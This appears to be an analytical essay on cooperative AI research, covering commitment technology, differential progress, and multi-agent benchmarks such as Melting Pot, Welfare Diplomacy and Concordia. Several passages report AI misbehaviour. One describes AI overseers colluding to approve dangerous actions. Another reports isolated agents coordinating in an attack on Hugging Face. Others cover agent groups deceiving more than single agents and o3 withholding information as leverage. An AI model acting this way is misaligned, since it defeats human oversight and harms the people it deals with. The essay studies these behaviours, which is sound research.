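Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that, according to Robert Powell, practically every failure to cooperate is a commitment problem. If the parties could commit to obeying a fair judge, the judge could settle any dispute. Dafoe credited Carl Shulman with a proposal for how AI might make this possible. Two rival AI systems would build a third together, each would verify that the third had no hidden bias, and both would hand over decisions to it.

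Such a technology would help with almost every problem on the 2020 agenda's list. But a system that can prove it will obey a judge may also be able to prove it will carry out a threat, and how much this matters depends on the stakes.

In the contract example, suppose one agent says it is committed to taking 9 of the 10. The other agent gets 1 if it gives in. If it refuses and the commitment is a bluff, assume they split the surplus and it gets 5. If it refuses and the commitment is real, talks fail. Let *p* be the chance that the commitment is real.

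In the ordinary case, failed talks give the target 0, so refusing is worth 5(1 − *p*) and giving in is better only if *p* is above 80 per cent. In the destructive case, failed talks give the target −1,000, so refusing is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* and giving in is better if *p* is above about 0.4 per cent.

Better commitment technology would therefore help a bully most in ordinary disputes, where a doubtful threat would otherwise fail. In destructive disputes, even a doubtful threat may work, and the technology adds the danger that a bully who would otherwise have backed down no longer can.

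One possible safeguard is to build systems that enforce a commitment only if everyone it affects has agreed to it. These could support contracts and perhaps Shulman's third system, but not threats. Deciding who is affected is hard. For example, when two firms agree to fix prices, their customers are affected but haven't consented. The technology might also work just as well without the safeguard.

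The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has funded research on this overlap. Its records list a grant of 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University for 2025 and 2026, to develop ways of measuring AI systems' ability to coerce. According to the grant description, some of the abilities behind coercion, such as making commitments more credible, are also essential for cooperation.

### Coordinating against outsiders

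In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin gave factory farming as an example of cooperation that harms outsiders. People became much better at cooperating during the industrial era, but animals could not take part in their agreements, and some people think the animals' suffering outweighs the human gains. Dafoe called this a possible cautionary tale for humans. AI systems that cooperate much better with each other than with people might leave people out of trade and decision-making.

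Coordination could also defeat safety measures. Suppose three AI systems vote on whether to allow another system's actions, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving a dangerous one. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will approve it 2.8 per cent of the time. If the systems coordinate so that they all approve the same dangerous actions, the figure is 10 per cent, the same as with a single overseer.

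In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reported that many supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and worked together in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *When Agents Collude* (2026) compares groups of agents with single agents under more controlled conditions, using seven models, four sets of instructions ranging from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure. Averaged across the models, groups deceived more persistently than single agents in all 20 combinations of instructions and pressure. The difference was largest when severe pressure conflicted with restrictive instructions, and smaller under ruthless instructions, perhaps because single agents already deceived so often.

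This comparison shows that agents can behave worse in a group than they do individually. The study did not compare groups that differed in cooperative skill, so it does not show whether teaching agents to cooperate better would make their behaviour worse still.

Coordination between AI systems is the hardest case for the claim that cooperativeness is robustly valuable. Rival AI systems could settle their disputes peacefully and divide the world's resources between them, leaving nothing for people. Someone who mainly feared threats and war between AI systems would consider this peace an important success. Critch and Krueger would consider it a disaster if people could not survive, and it is not the outcome Dafoe and colleagues had in mind.

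Both aims can still justify research into detecting and preventing collusion. In reply to a comment on the introductory EA Forum post *Cooperative AI*, a CAIF staff member said this was one of the priority areas in the foundation's grant call at the time. The commenter had raised the problem with some CLR researchers and had the impression that it was new to them.

### Differential progress as a common standard

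In March 2022, a year after calling cooperativeness robustly valuable, Clifton recommended a more selective approach. He and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student who had received support from CLR, gave a seminar for the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). According to CAIF's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), they argued that skills that help agents succeed among other agents can reduce social welfare, even when they are central to cooperation. They wanted CAIF to concentrate on skills that reliably improve welfare. They called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence" and presented early work on how to define and measure it.

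The Cooperative AI Foundation has adopted the idea of differential progress. It now defines cooperative capabilities as those that increase social welfare in a wide range of environments, and it wants research to advance them significantly relative to dual-use capabilities, such as those useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others. BlueDot Impact also teaches differential progress, alongside CLR's research agenda, in *Unit 6* of a course on AI risk.

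People with either aim can accept this standard, though they may apply it differently. Suppose a skill raises welfare by 10 in 99 out of 100 equally likely environments and lowers it by 500 in the other one. The average gain is 4.9. If the loss in the bad environment is 5,000 instead, the average is a loss of 40.1. In both cases the skill raises welfare in a wide range of environments. A funder still has to decide how bad the exception is, and people with the two aims are most likely to disagree about that.

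Researchers also need to define the harmful skills if they want to measure them separately. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which one agent can deliberately steer another:

- Persuasion provides information, arguments or framings that the target uses in its own reasoning.
- Deception gives the target false information.
- Coercion changes the target's incentives by threatening and imposing costs.

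An AI agent can be coerced even if it doesn't feel pain, because a threat can target something it depends on, such as a tool or its ability to finish a task. The three methods can also work together. For example, an agent might lie about the target's alternatives to make a threat more effective. A test that measured only honest persuasion could therefore miss part of what makes an agent dangerous.

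### What agents can do and what they tend to do

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* separates capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). It made understanding and evaluating each of these its two highest research priorities. An agent may be able to find a fair deal but prefer to make threats, or it may want a fair deal but lack the skill to find one.

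Cooperative AI, as Dafoe describes it, takes agents' goals as given, while the conflict-reduction aim is also concerned with those goals. Clifton pointed out in the Center on Long-Term Risk overview that misaligned agents may not want to use good bargaining methods, and that agents that strongly want efficient agreements may discover such methods on their own. He therefore hoped to find motivations to avoid catastrophic conflict that would persist even if a system became misaligned in other ways.

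Good propensities are hard to specify. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives punitiveness as an example of a tendency that can support cooperation in one context and cause conflict in another. It also warns against agents that anyone can exploit. An agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma would benefit those it deals with, but few people would choose it to represent them.

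Several recent experiments show that AI agents able to cooperate are not always willing to. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) simulated a workplace in which ten copies of the same model worked for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information that other agents might hold. Agents kept any information they sent, so sharing never reduced their own earnings. The researchers told all the agents to cooperate to maximise total revenue.

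A simple program that requested, shared and submitted everything promptly completed about 204 tasks, and the researchers compared the models with this maximum. They also ran two other versions. In one, software made every request, so the agents mainly had to decide whether to share. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows results for five of the eight models as percentages of the maximum, rounded to whole numbers.

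| | Agents do everything | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| **o3-mini** | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 |

OpenAI's o3 did nearly perfectly when it didn't have to share information and very badly when it did. In 39.3 per cent of its private reasoning entries, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. When the researchers gave agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information they shared, o3's output almost tripled.

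Yadav and colleagues treat the poor results with automatic requests as evidence that agents withheld information, but the requests may have changed the agents' behavior in some other way. Both o3-mini and GPT-5-mini completed fewer tasks when software made the requests than when they did everything themselves, although a willing agent should have found it easier to help. The researchers found no significant link between general capability and performance, but eight models are too few to rule one out.

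In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 standard games. The models coordinated similarly well and reasoned a similar number of steps ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concluded that capability benchmark scores could not predict these differences.

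The last round of a repeated game is especially informative because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round. The newest Google models cooperated until the last round and then always defected. A negotiator might prefer the Google models' behaviour in ordinary business, since an agent that cooperates without prospect of reward may be easy to exploit. The same behaviour is more worrying in a conflict that could destroy one side, because the loser could never retaliate.

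Both studies support CAIF's decision to evaluate propensities separately, but they provide less evidence about catastrophic conflict. In one study, agents lost nothing by sharing, and the other used standard games rather than real disputes, so neither shows how agents would behave under serious threats. Developers have also since released more capable models than those Yadav and colleagues tested.

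### Can researchers separate the skills?

Differential progress is possible only if researchers can advance helpful skills more than harmful ones. This is doubtful for modelling others, since an agent needs to understand false beliefs both to correct them and to create them. It is also doubtful for commitment, because keeping a promise under pressure takes much the same ability as carrying out a threat.

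The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* invites proposals on how far it is possible to advance beneficial cooperative capabilities more than harmful ones, and on whether a given capability does more good than harm overall or only in some settings.

Separation may be easier for dispositions and for tools. A commenter on *Cooperative AI* suggested that the AI system best at building trust probably could not also be the best at lying, because training for one works against training for the other. This is conjecture, and a skilled liar also benefits from seeming trustworthy. Tools have clearer limits, since a mediator that both sides can inspect, or a device that proves when and where a photograph was taken, helps people establish facts without making either side a better negotiator.

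*Cooperative AI* accepts that understanding, communication and commitment are potentially dangerous, but replies that others are developing these skills anyway. On this view, the field should study the skills as they emerge, encourage beneficial uses and suppress harmful ones, rather than advance the skills itself. The improvement in deception from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from general progress in language models, which lends this reply some support.

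If companies will develop a skill anyway, research that only speeds it up does less harm than it first appears, but also less good, because people would have received the benefits anyway. Suppose a company would have taught its agents to make binding commitments five years from now, and a grant brings this forward by a year. The grant adds a year of better contracts, but also a year of more credible threats. The reply therefore supports research that changes how people use a skill, or that prepares safeguards before agents acquire it, more than research that makes agents more skilled.

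That would strengthen the case under both aims for mediators, tests for coercion and research on motivations, and weaken it for general training in negotiation, unless researchers could show that such training improved honest bargaining more than it improved deception and threats. They could test this by training one group of agents to bargain honestly, leaving a similar group untrained, and measuring how well both groups deceive and coerce. The recent experiments instead compared existing models, or single agents with groups.

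## How each side measures success

Someone who wants AI to improve cooperation in general can judge agents by how well the parties do on average. Someone who wants to prevent catastrophic conflict also needs to know how often the worst failures happen and how much damage they do. Most of the field's tests, including several that researchers from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) helped design, report averages.

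### Melting Pot

In 2021 researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning had no widely accepted set of tests. DeepMind's *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) offered one with 21 simulated worlds and more than 80 test scenarios. In Clean Up, one of these worlds, players earn rewards for harvesting berries. The berries grow poorly if the river gets too dirty, but nobody earns anything for cleaning it. Other worlds turn the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt into games for eight players who move around a map.

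Leibo and colleagues explain the purpose with self-driving cars. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so they need to behave well in both situations. In Melting Pot, researchers train a group of agents in one of the worlds and then test them with bots that the agents have never met. There are three kinds of test:

- In resident mode, the trained agents outnumber the bots. This shows whether their cooperation survives the arrival of a few strangers.
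- In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the agents have to adapt to the bots' conventions.
- In universalization mode, every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the bots' rewards. The researchers rescaled it so that the worst agents got 0 and the best got 1.

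Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, each with a selfish version, in which agents pursued their own rewards, and a prosocial version, in which they shared rewards during training. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In the Stag Hunt, for example, some of them did as well as selfish agents in training but not much better than random when they met strangers. They had only played with cooperators, so they had not learned to deal with defectors. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. High joint welfare in training is therefore weak evidence of how agents will do with unfamiliar partners.

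An average also doesn't measure how the rewards are distributed. Four players who get 5 each have the same average as three who get 9 and one who loses 7. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggested also measuring the bots' average reward and how equally they share it. Their equality measure runs from 0 to 1, but it treats every loss as zero. It is 0.75 if four bots get 4, 4, 4 and 0, and still 0.75 if the last bot loses 1,000 instead. The bots' average would fall from 3 to −247, but only if the disaster happened during the test.

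*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded DeepMind's first suite, and Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) sponsored a contest based on the suite at NeurIPS 2023. One aim listed in CAIF's *Cooperative AI Contest* is to "build consensus on metrics for cooperation".

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios the teams had not seen in full. Eight teams beat the best earlier agents, some with hand-written rules instead of learning. The organisers, who included Clifton, Conitzer and CAIF's Lewis Hammond, defined social welfare as the sum of the players' rewards. They said they chose the sum for simplicity and took no position on the best way to combine people's preferences.

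The 2023 Melting Pot contest ranked teams only by their own agents' average reward. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares these rewards with those of the bots and says the comparison supports also using other measures. Like the original suite, the contest did not separately record how bad the worst failures were.

### A disagreement about what is fair

Total reward is a good measure of success only if the parties agree that the total is what matters. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when they don't. CLR staff wrote it with Dafoe, so leading supporters of both aims worked on it.

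In the simplest example, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They get nothing unless they choose the same one.

| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total, 5 rather than 4. Stravinsky gives equal payoffs and is better for the player who would get less from Bach. The players could also toss a fair coin, which would give them 3 and 1.5 on average. The product of their average payoffs, which economists call Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash, would then be 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. If the coin picks Bach with probability *p*, the players expect 2 + 2*p* and 2 − *p*. The product is 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which is highest when *p* is one half.

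Each of these three solutions follows from a reasonable principle. No reasonable principle justifies 0 for both players, but two well-meaning agents can still end up there. If one company trains the first agent to maximise the total and another trains the second to favour equality, the first will choose Bach and the second will choose Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

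Some disagreements are not about fairness. Suppose two players must choose between an agreement that gives them 15 and 10 and one that gives them 1 and 11. The second player prefers the latter, but no impartial principle supports it, because it has a lower total, is less equal and leaves the worse-off player with less. In a symmetric game where the agreements give 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, every impartial principle supports flipping a fair coin, which gives each player 2.5 on average. The difficult cases are asymmetric games in which impartial principles conflict.

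### Self-play and cross-play

Stastny and colleagues tested learning agents in four games. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

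The other two games, a repeated concert game and a new version of the Coin Game, were asymmetric bargaining problems. The new Coin Game has two kinds of coin. Players can collect a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and one player benefits more from it than the other. A disagreement coin belongs to one player, who can collect it alone. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff, but a more equal result requires letting the player who benefits less take some disagreement coins without being punished.

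The agents used two learning methods, both of which were known to produce cooperation in social dilemmas:

- Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) makes each agent take account of how its partner will learn.
- Approximate Markov tit-for-tat gives an agent a cooperative policy and a punishment policy. The agent switches to punishment when its partner seems to defect. The researchers trained some of these agents to maximise total reward and others to maximise total reward minus a penalty for inequality.

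Researchers tested agents both in self-play, with the partners they had trained with, and in cross-play, with partners trained separately. Cross-play is more realistic for two companies that develop their negotiating agents independently. A score of 0 meant cooperation had failed completely, and 1 meant the result was the best possible under at least one of the principles in the test, so the researchers did not have to decide which principle was right.

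In the two social dilemmas, agents usually cooperated in both self-play and cross-play. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same principle and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA agents had no assigned principle but still failed in the concert game, because some pairs learned to choose Bach and others Stravinsky, so agents from different pairs often chose different concerts.

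### More flexible agents

The tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner with a different idea of fairness for a defector and punished it. Stastny and colleagues therefore developed norm-adaptive agents, which can follow more than one principle. Before punishing its partner, a norm-adaptive agent checks whether the partner is following another principle on the agent's list. If so, the agent picks a principle from the list again at random. It punishes only behaviour that it still considers defection.

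The table shows the tit-for-tat agents' cross-play scores in the new Coin Game. A flexible agent accepts both principles.

| | Second agent: total reward | Second agent: equality | Second agent: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: total reward** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent: flexible** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation nearly collapsed, with a score of 0.12, when the first agent wanted the highest total and the second wanted equality. When they swapped principles, the score was 0.92. This is probably because the first agent benefits more from the cooperation coins, so a second agent that favours equality takes extra coins and the first punishes it. After the swap, the second agent only wants the highest total and takes nothing that the first would object to. In the original arrangement, the score rose to 0.69 when the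 second agent was flexible and to 0.91 when the first was.

The nine scores average 0.79, even though one combination almost always fails. Reporting only the average could make these agents look fairly safe to deploy with strangers.

Flexible agents are also easier to exploit. If two flexible agents in the concert game end up at each concert equally often, their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5, ignoring the few rounds they lose before agreeing. The next table compares these payoffs with those when one or both agents insist on their preferred concert.

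| | Second agent is flexible | Second agent insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First agent insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does better by insisting if the other is flexible, but if both insist, they get nothing. This is the same problem as in the earlier contract example, except that the companies now face it when they decide how flexible to make their agents.

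Stastny and colleagues show that there is a limit to how well agents can do without becoming exploitable. Suppose the Bach agreement and the Stravinsky agreement are both equilibria, and the agents follow different ones. The first agent can't get more than 2 per round by following its Bach policy against a partner that follows the Stravinsky policy. If it could, it would gain by leaving the Stravinsky agreement, which would then not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, the second agent can't get more than 1, so together they get at most 3, compared with 4 or 5 if they agree. To do better with partners that have different principles, an agent must use a policy that others can exploit.

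The experiments assumed that agents knew each other's rewards, and the researchers wrote the list of principles themselves. Real negotiators often hide what they want, which would make it harder to tell a different view of fairness from a selfish demand.

The scores measure how much of the possible gain the agents lost, but not whether a failure did further damage. In the earlier contract example, a breakdown would score 0 whether the companies only lost their deal or each also lost 1,000. The paper explains one way agents with good intentions could get into a destructive conflict, but its measure would not distinguish that conflict from a missed concert.

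### Welfare Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers in early twentieth-century Europe negotiate and fight over 34 supply centres, and the first to control 18 wins. A player's success comes at the others' expense, so skilled players rely heavily on deception and betrayal. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules to make lasting cooperation possible. Gabriel Mukobi was at Stanford, Hannah Erlebach did her work as a summer fellow at CLR, and Clifton and Hammond were co-authors.

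In their version, a power earns points each winter equal to its supply centres minus its military units. A power with five centres and three units earns 2 points. It would earn 5 if it disbanded all its units, but doing so may tempt its neighbours to invade. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to earn as many points as possible, whatever the others earn.

Mukobi and colleagues proved that peace can be stable in a simplified version of their game with at least six players. Everyone can disarm in the last winter with little risk, because nobody has time left to attack. Disarming earlier earns everyone more, but it takes more cooperative skill, because the peaceful players must be able to rearm together and punish an attacker. The researchers also built a version in which two players want the same neutral centre. Either could have it in a stable agreement, so the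 two must bargain over who gets it.

The main experiments tested six language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in games lasting ten in-game years. The researchers measured cooperation by Nash welfare, calculated as the product of the seven powers' average points per year. They reported the seventh root of this product to put it on the same scale as one power's points.

This measure falls much more sharply than a simple average if one power does very badly. If six powers each earn 5 points a year and one earns 1, the average is about 4.4, but the seventh root of the product is about 4.0. If that one power earns nothing, the average is about 4.3, but the root is 0.

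GPT-4 scored highest when all seven players used the same model. Both it and Claude 2.0 did better than players who moved at random, but many of the other agents did not. Allowing more rounds of messages improved cooperation. The agents captured far fewer centres from each other than similar agents did in ordinary Diplomacy, which suggests the new rules encouraged less aggressive play.

The researchers then tested whether an attacker could exploit these peaceful agents. The attacker behaved like a normal GPT-4 player until three years had passed or the other players had ten or fewer units between them. It then switched to a program trained to play ordinary Diplomacy and started conquering its neighbours. Once it had more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it disarmed again to collect points.

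A single attacker could exploit the others. In one game, Germany captured one of England's home centres, but England's agent still wrote that Germany was upholding its non-aggression pacts. France's agent detected the attack and expressed hope that Germany would stay committed to peace. The agents disarmed together easily, but they rarely defended themselves or organised a joint response.

This is the most useful of these tests for someone worried about conflict, because it looks for a strategy that makes cooperation fail. But it measures how much the attacker gains, not how much the victims lose. With two attackers, the researchers used the gain of the less successful one. The exploitability score then fell because the attackers had to share what they took, even though they conquered more of the map.

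Nash welfare is also limited because it can't fall below zero. A power that loses everything in the first year gets zero points, the same as one that survives the whole game with as many units as centres. The measure is sensitive to very low payoffs, but it can't record a disaster that leaves a player worse off than having nothing.

Cost also limits the evidence. Most games used more than three million tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, so the researchers could run only five games under most conditions, and they ran only one for each set of attackers. The models are now several generations old, and the researchers acknowledged that lessons from Diplomacy may not apply to real negotiations.

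### The Concordia contest

At NeurIPS 2024, a year after the Melting Pot contest, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and Google DeepMind sponsored another contest, this time for language-model agents. CAIF still hoped to "establish consensus on metrics for cooperation". *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Joel Leibo, who led the work on Melting Pot, was a co-author, as were Clifton and Hammond.

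Concordia is a simulator in which agents describe in words what they want to do, and another program, the game master, decides what happens. The contest used five types of situation:

- Friends try to agree on a pub, although they prefer different ones and some may be unexpectedly closed.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages, knowing that each can earn more by working while the others strike.
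- The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show discuss and play a series of games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

Twenty-five teams submitted agents. All had to use the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the contest compared the code that teams wrote around the model. The organisers tested the agents in 14 new scenarios, some with the agents in the majority and others with them in the minority. The best agents also played with each other.

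The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, but averages varied greatly between scenarios, with one close to 0.9. Agents did worse in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" that the organisers used for comparison.

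Some participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues suggest that teams may have fitted their agents too closely to those scenarios, so the low final scores do not necessarily show the limit of what language models could do. Gemma 2 was also small, and far more capable models are now available.

The organisers converted each score to the 0-to-1 scale using the lowest and highest possible results in that scenario. This lets readers compare scores from scenarios about fruit prices and village alliances, but it removes the difference in stakes. The worst outcome scores 0 whether merchants fail to sell fruit or raiders overrun two villages, so the scores show which situations agents find difficult but not which failures would matter most.

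### Newer tests of language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared ways of helping agents cooperate. Conitzer was one of the co-authors. They found that recent language models consistently defected in social dilemmas that they played only once, whether or not the models reasoned before answering. The researchers then tried four remedies in four different dilemmas:

- The agents played the same game many times.
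- The agents could see each other's reputations.
- A mediator could make decisions for any agents that delegated to it.
- The agents could agree on contracts that required payments depending on the outcome.

Contracts and mediation worked best for capable models. Repetition was much less effective when agents kept meeting different partners. This is a problem for agents on the internet, which may deal with a stranger only once.

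The result supports the interest in institutions among those who seek broad benefits, since agents that would otherwise defect can cooperate under better rules. It is less reassuring about catastrophic conflict, since no court can reliably enforce contracts between great powers. The comparison shows which remedies produce more cooperation, but not what happens if the contract or mediator fails when the stakes are high.

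A second benchmark, *M3-BENCH* (2026), tests a wider range of behaviour. It begins with simple choices that reveal how selfish, trusting or cautious an agent is. Later levels include repeated games, group dilemmas and conversations in which agents have secret roles. The repeated games test how agents retaliate, forgive and repair relationships. The conversations test persuasion, deception and alliance-building.

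These categories are useful to people who aim to reduce conflict. Two agents may cooperate equally often, but one may forgive an apparent defection while the other responds with the permanent punishment that Clifton warned about. *M3-BENCH* could reveal such a difference. But it tests retaliation in a game, which gives little evidence of how far an agent would go if it could destroy a rival.

The earlier experiments by Yadav and colleagues and by Affonso also reported averages, and neither study measured the severity of a failure.

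### The limits of testing for rare disasters

Recording severity would solve only part of the problem, because a test may never produce the disaster it is meant to measure. Suppose researchers compare two pairs of agents that negotiate for companies, and each company gets 5 if talks succeed. The first pair fails 2 per cent of the time, and when it does, the companies lose only the deal. The second pair almost always succeeds, but once in 10,000 negotiations it starts a conflict in which each company loses 1,000.

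Both pairs have an average payoff of about 4.9. Someone who cares only about the average should be indifferent between them, while someone who wants to avoid destructive conflict should strongly prefer the first pair. But the second pair has a 90 per cent chance of completing a test of 1,000 negotiations without a disaster, in which case it would score a perfect 5 and look better than the first pair by any measure.

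If a test runs 1,000 independent trials without a disaster, researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of disaster is no higher than about 0.3 per cent per trial. This is because, if the chance per trial is *p*, the chance of seeing no disasters in 1,000 trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003.

An upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the chance of disaster may be good enough for a system that haggles over fruit, but not for one that controls weapons or could destroy a company. If the true chance were 0.3 per cent, 10,000 negotiations would lead to about 30 disasters. To bring the upper bound down to one in a million, researchers would need about 3 million trials without a disaster.

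Existing tests are much smaller. The Melting Pot contest used 80 episodes per submission in its final evaluation. If none of them contained a disaster, the upper bound would be about 3.7 per cent. For five games of Welfare Diplomacy, it would be about 45 per cent. Running 1,000 of those games would take more than 3 billion tokens and would still leave the upper bound at 0.3 per cent. (The researchers designed neither test to estimate the chance of a disaster.)

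These bounds apply only to conditions like those in the test. Agents may behave differently with higher stakes, unfamiliar partners or a real opportunity to make threats. Mukobi and colleagues warned that developers could also overfit a system to a benchmark, making it seem more cooperative in the test than it is in use. Repeated trials may not be independent either. If every agent is a copy of the same model, one hidden flaw could affect them all.

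Researchers can learn more from each trial by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a disaster can happen only after a false alarm, and false alarms occur in one negotiation out of 1,000. If researchers create a false alarm in all 1,000 trials and see no disaster, the upper bound on the chance of disaster after a false alarm is 0.3 per cent. Multiplying this by one in 1,000 gives an upper bound of about three in a million for negotiations in general, which would otherwise take about a million ordinary trials without a disaster to establish.

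The calculation depends on knowing what could cause a disaster. One approach is to start with Clifton's list of causes, such as private information and incompatible commitments. Another is to build agents that try to exploit the others, as Mukobi and colleagues did on a small scale. Neither approach can rule out a cause nobody has thought of, but both are more likely to find a serious problem than repeating ordinary negotiations.

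### How CLR assessed its own research

In its review of 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk had senior staff consider whether its research had made relevant progress, reached its intended audience and received positive feedback. It could not count the conflicts it had prevented, because the conflicts it worried about had not happened and might never. The staff concluded that they had made progress, partly because they had better models of how future conflicts might arise.

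CLR collected systematic feedback on large community-building and operations projects, but acknowledged that it did not conduct "any systematic evaluation of our research, especially from external peers". It had planned to start in 2021 but lacked the staff time. It also thought its unusual priorities made such an evaluation difficult.

Some outside researchers had assessed CLR's work, since two NeurIPS workshops accepted the paper on normative disagreement. Workshop reviewers can judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, but not whether it makes astronomical suffering less likely, which no outside expert could have measured directly. But CLR could have asked experts to check individual steps in its reasoning, such as whether companies are likely to give their agents incompatible principles and whether developers would use flexible agents if rivals could exploit them.

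## Effects on which research was funded and pursued

Nobody can measure how much a project lowers the chance of a catastrophic conflict, so funders have to judge research by other means. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) asks three questions about an area of work:

- Importance: is it likely to contribute much to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI systems, for the benefit of all?
- Neglectedness: is someone likely to do it anyway?
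- Tractability: is it an area where researchers can make good progress?

Academics also care about tractability, but CAIF judges importance and neglectedness in its own way. A result can be very important within game theory and still do little to make future AI systems cooperative. If several groups are already competing to solve a problem, one of them will probably succeed without CAIF's money.

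People with either aim can use these questions, though they will often disagree about how important a problem is. Under both aims, research on conflict is probably favoured because it is more neglected. Companies can sell an agent that negotiates well, but they have little commercial reason to study why an agent becomes spiteful.

### From a wide call to a narrow one

In 2024 CAIF invited proposals at four deadlines during the year. It gave this call, *Cooperative AI*, the widest scope that its mission allowed.

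According to *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) funded three proposals for about £660,000 and asked for revisions to two more, worth about £170,000. It had budgeted more than twice as much. A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, and CAIF had never funded a proposal without conditions or revisions. Its grants therefore depended on what researchers proposed as well as on what CAIF wanted to fund.

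For 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) named six research areas and required applicants to choose at least one. Two were the high-priority areas described earlier, on capabilities and propensities. CAIF's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency* lists the other four: incentives for AI agents to cooperate, AI that helps people cooperate, the monitoring and control of changing networks of agents, and the effects of information and transparency. At the same time, CAIF moved grant decisions from outside advisers to its own staff, partly to keep the decisions consistent with its strategy.

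The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) thinks the most important failures happen between agents with different objectives, so it is much less likely to fund research on agents with identical interests. In *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, it rules out methods that work only if agents share rewards, as the prosocial agents in Melting Pot did, because agents in the real world will have different developers and some will be selfish. CAIF also does not expect to fund research on cooperating with a complete stranger at the first attempt, because it thinks few crucial problems require this.

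According to its *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) does not expect to fund work on self-driving cars, social media or market efficiency unless researchers use these as test cases for conclusions that also apply to other important problems. Dafoe and colleagues, though, used self-driving cars to illustrate all four cooperative capabilities. CAIF wants tools that help people deal with climate change, armed conflict, large-scale democracy and the design of institutions for a society with many AI agents.

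In its 2025 guidelines, the Cooperative AI Foundation prefers work that could do good on a very large scale. Its examples, one suited to each aim, are AI tools that help vast populations make decisions together and technical research on how to avoid the most severe kinds of conflict involving AI systems. Both examples were already in the 2024 call, so this preference is older than the narrower scope.

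The preference for high stakes can be explained without assuming that the conflict-reduction aim had succeeded. Car companies already pay for research on self-driving cars, so it is not neglected. Dafoe and colleagues had also used war, pandemics and climate change to show how large the benefits of cooperation could eventually be. A supporter of the broad-benefit aim could therefore have written the same exclusions.

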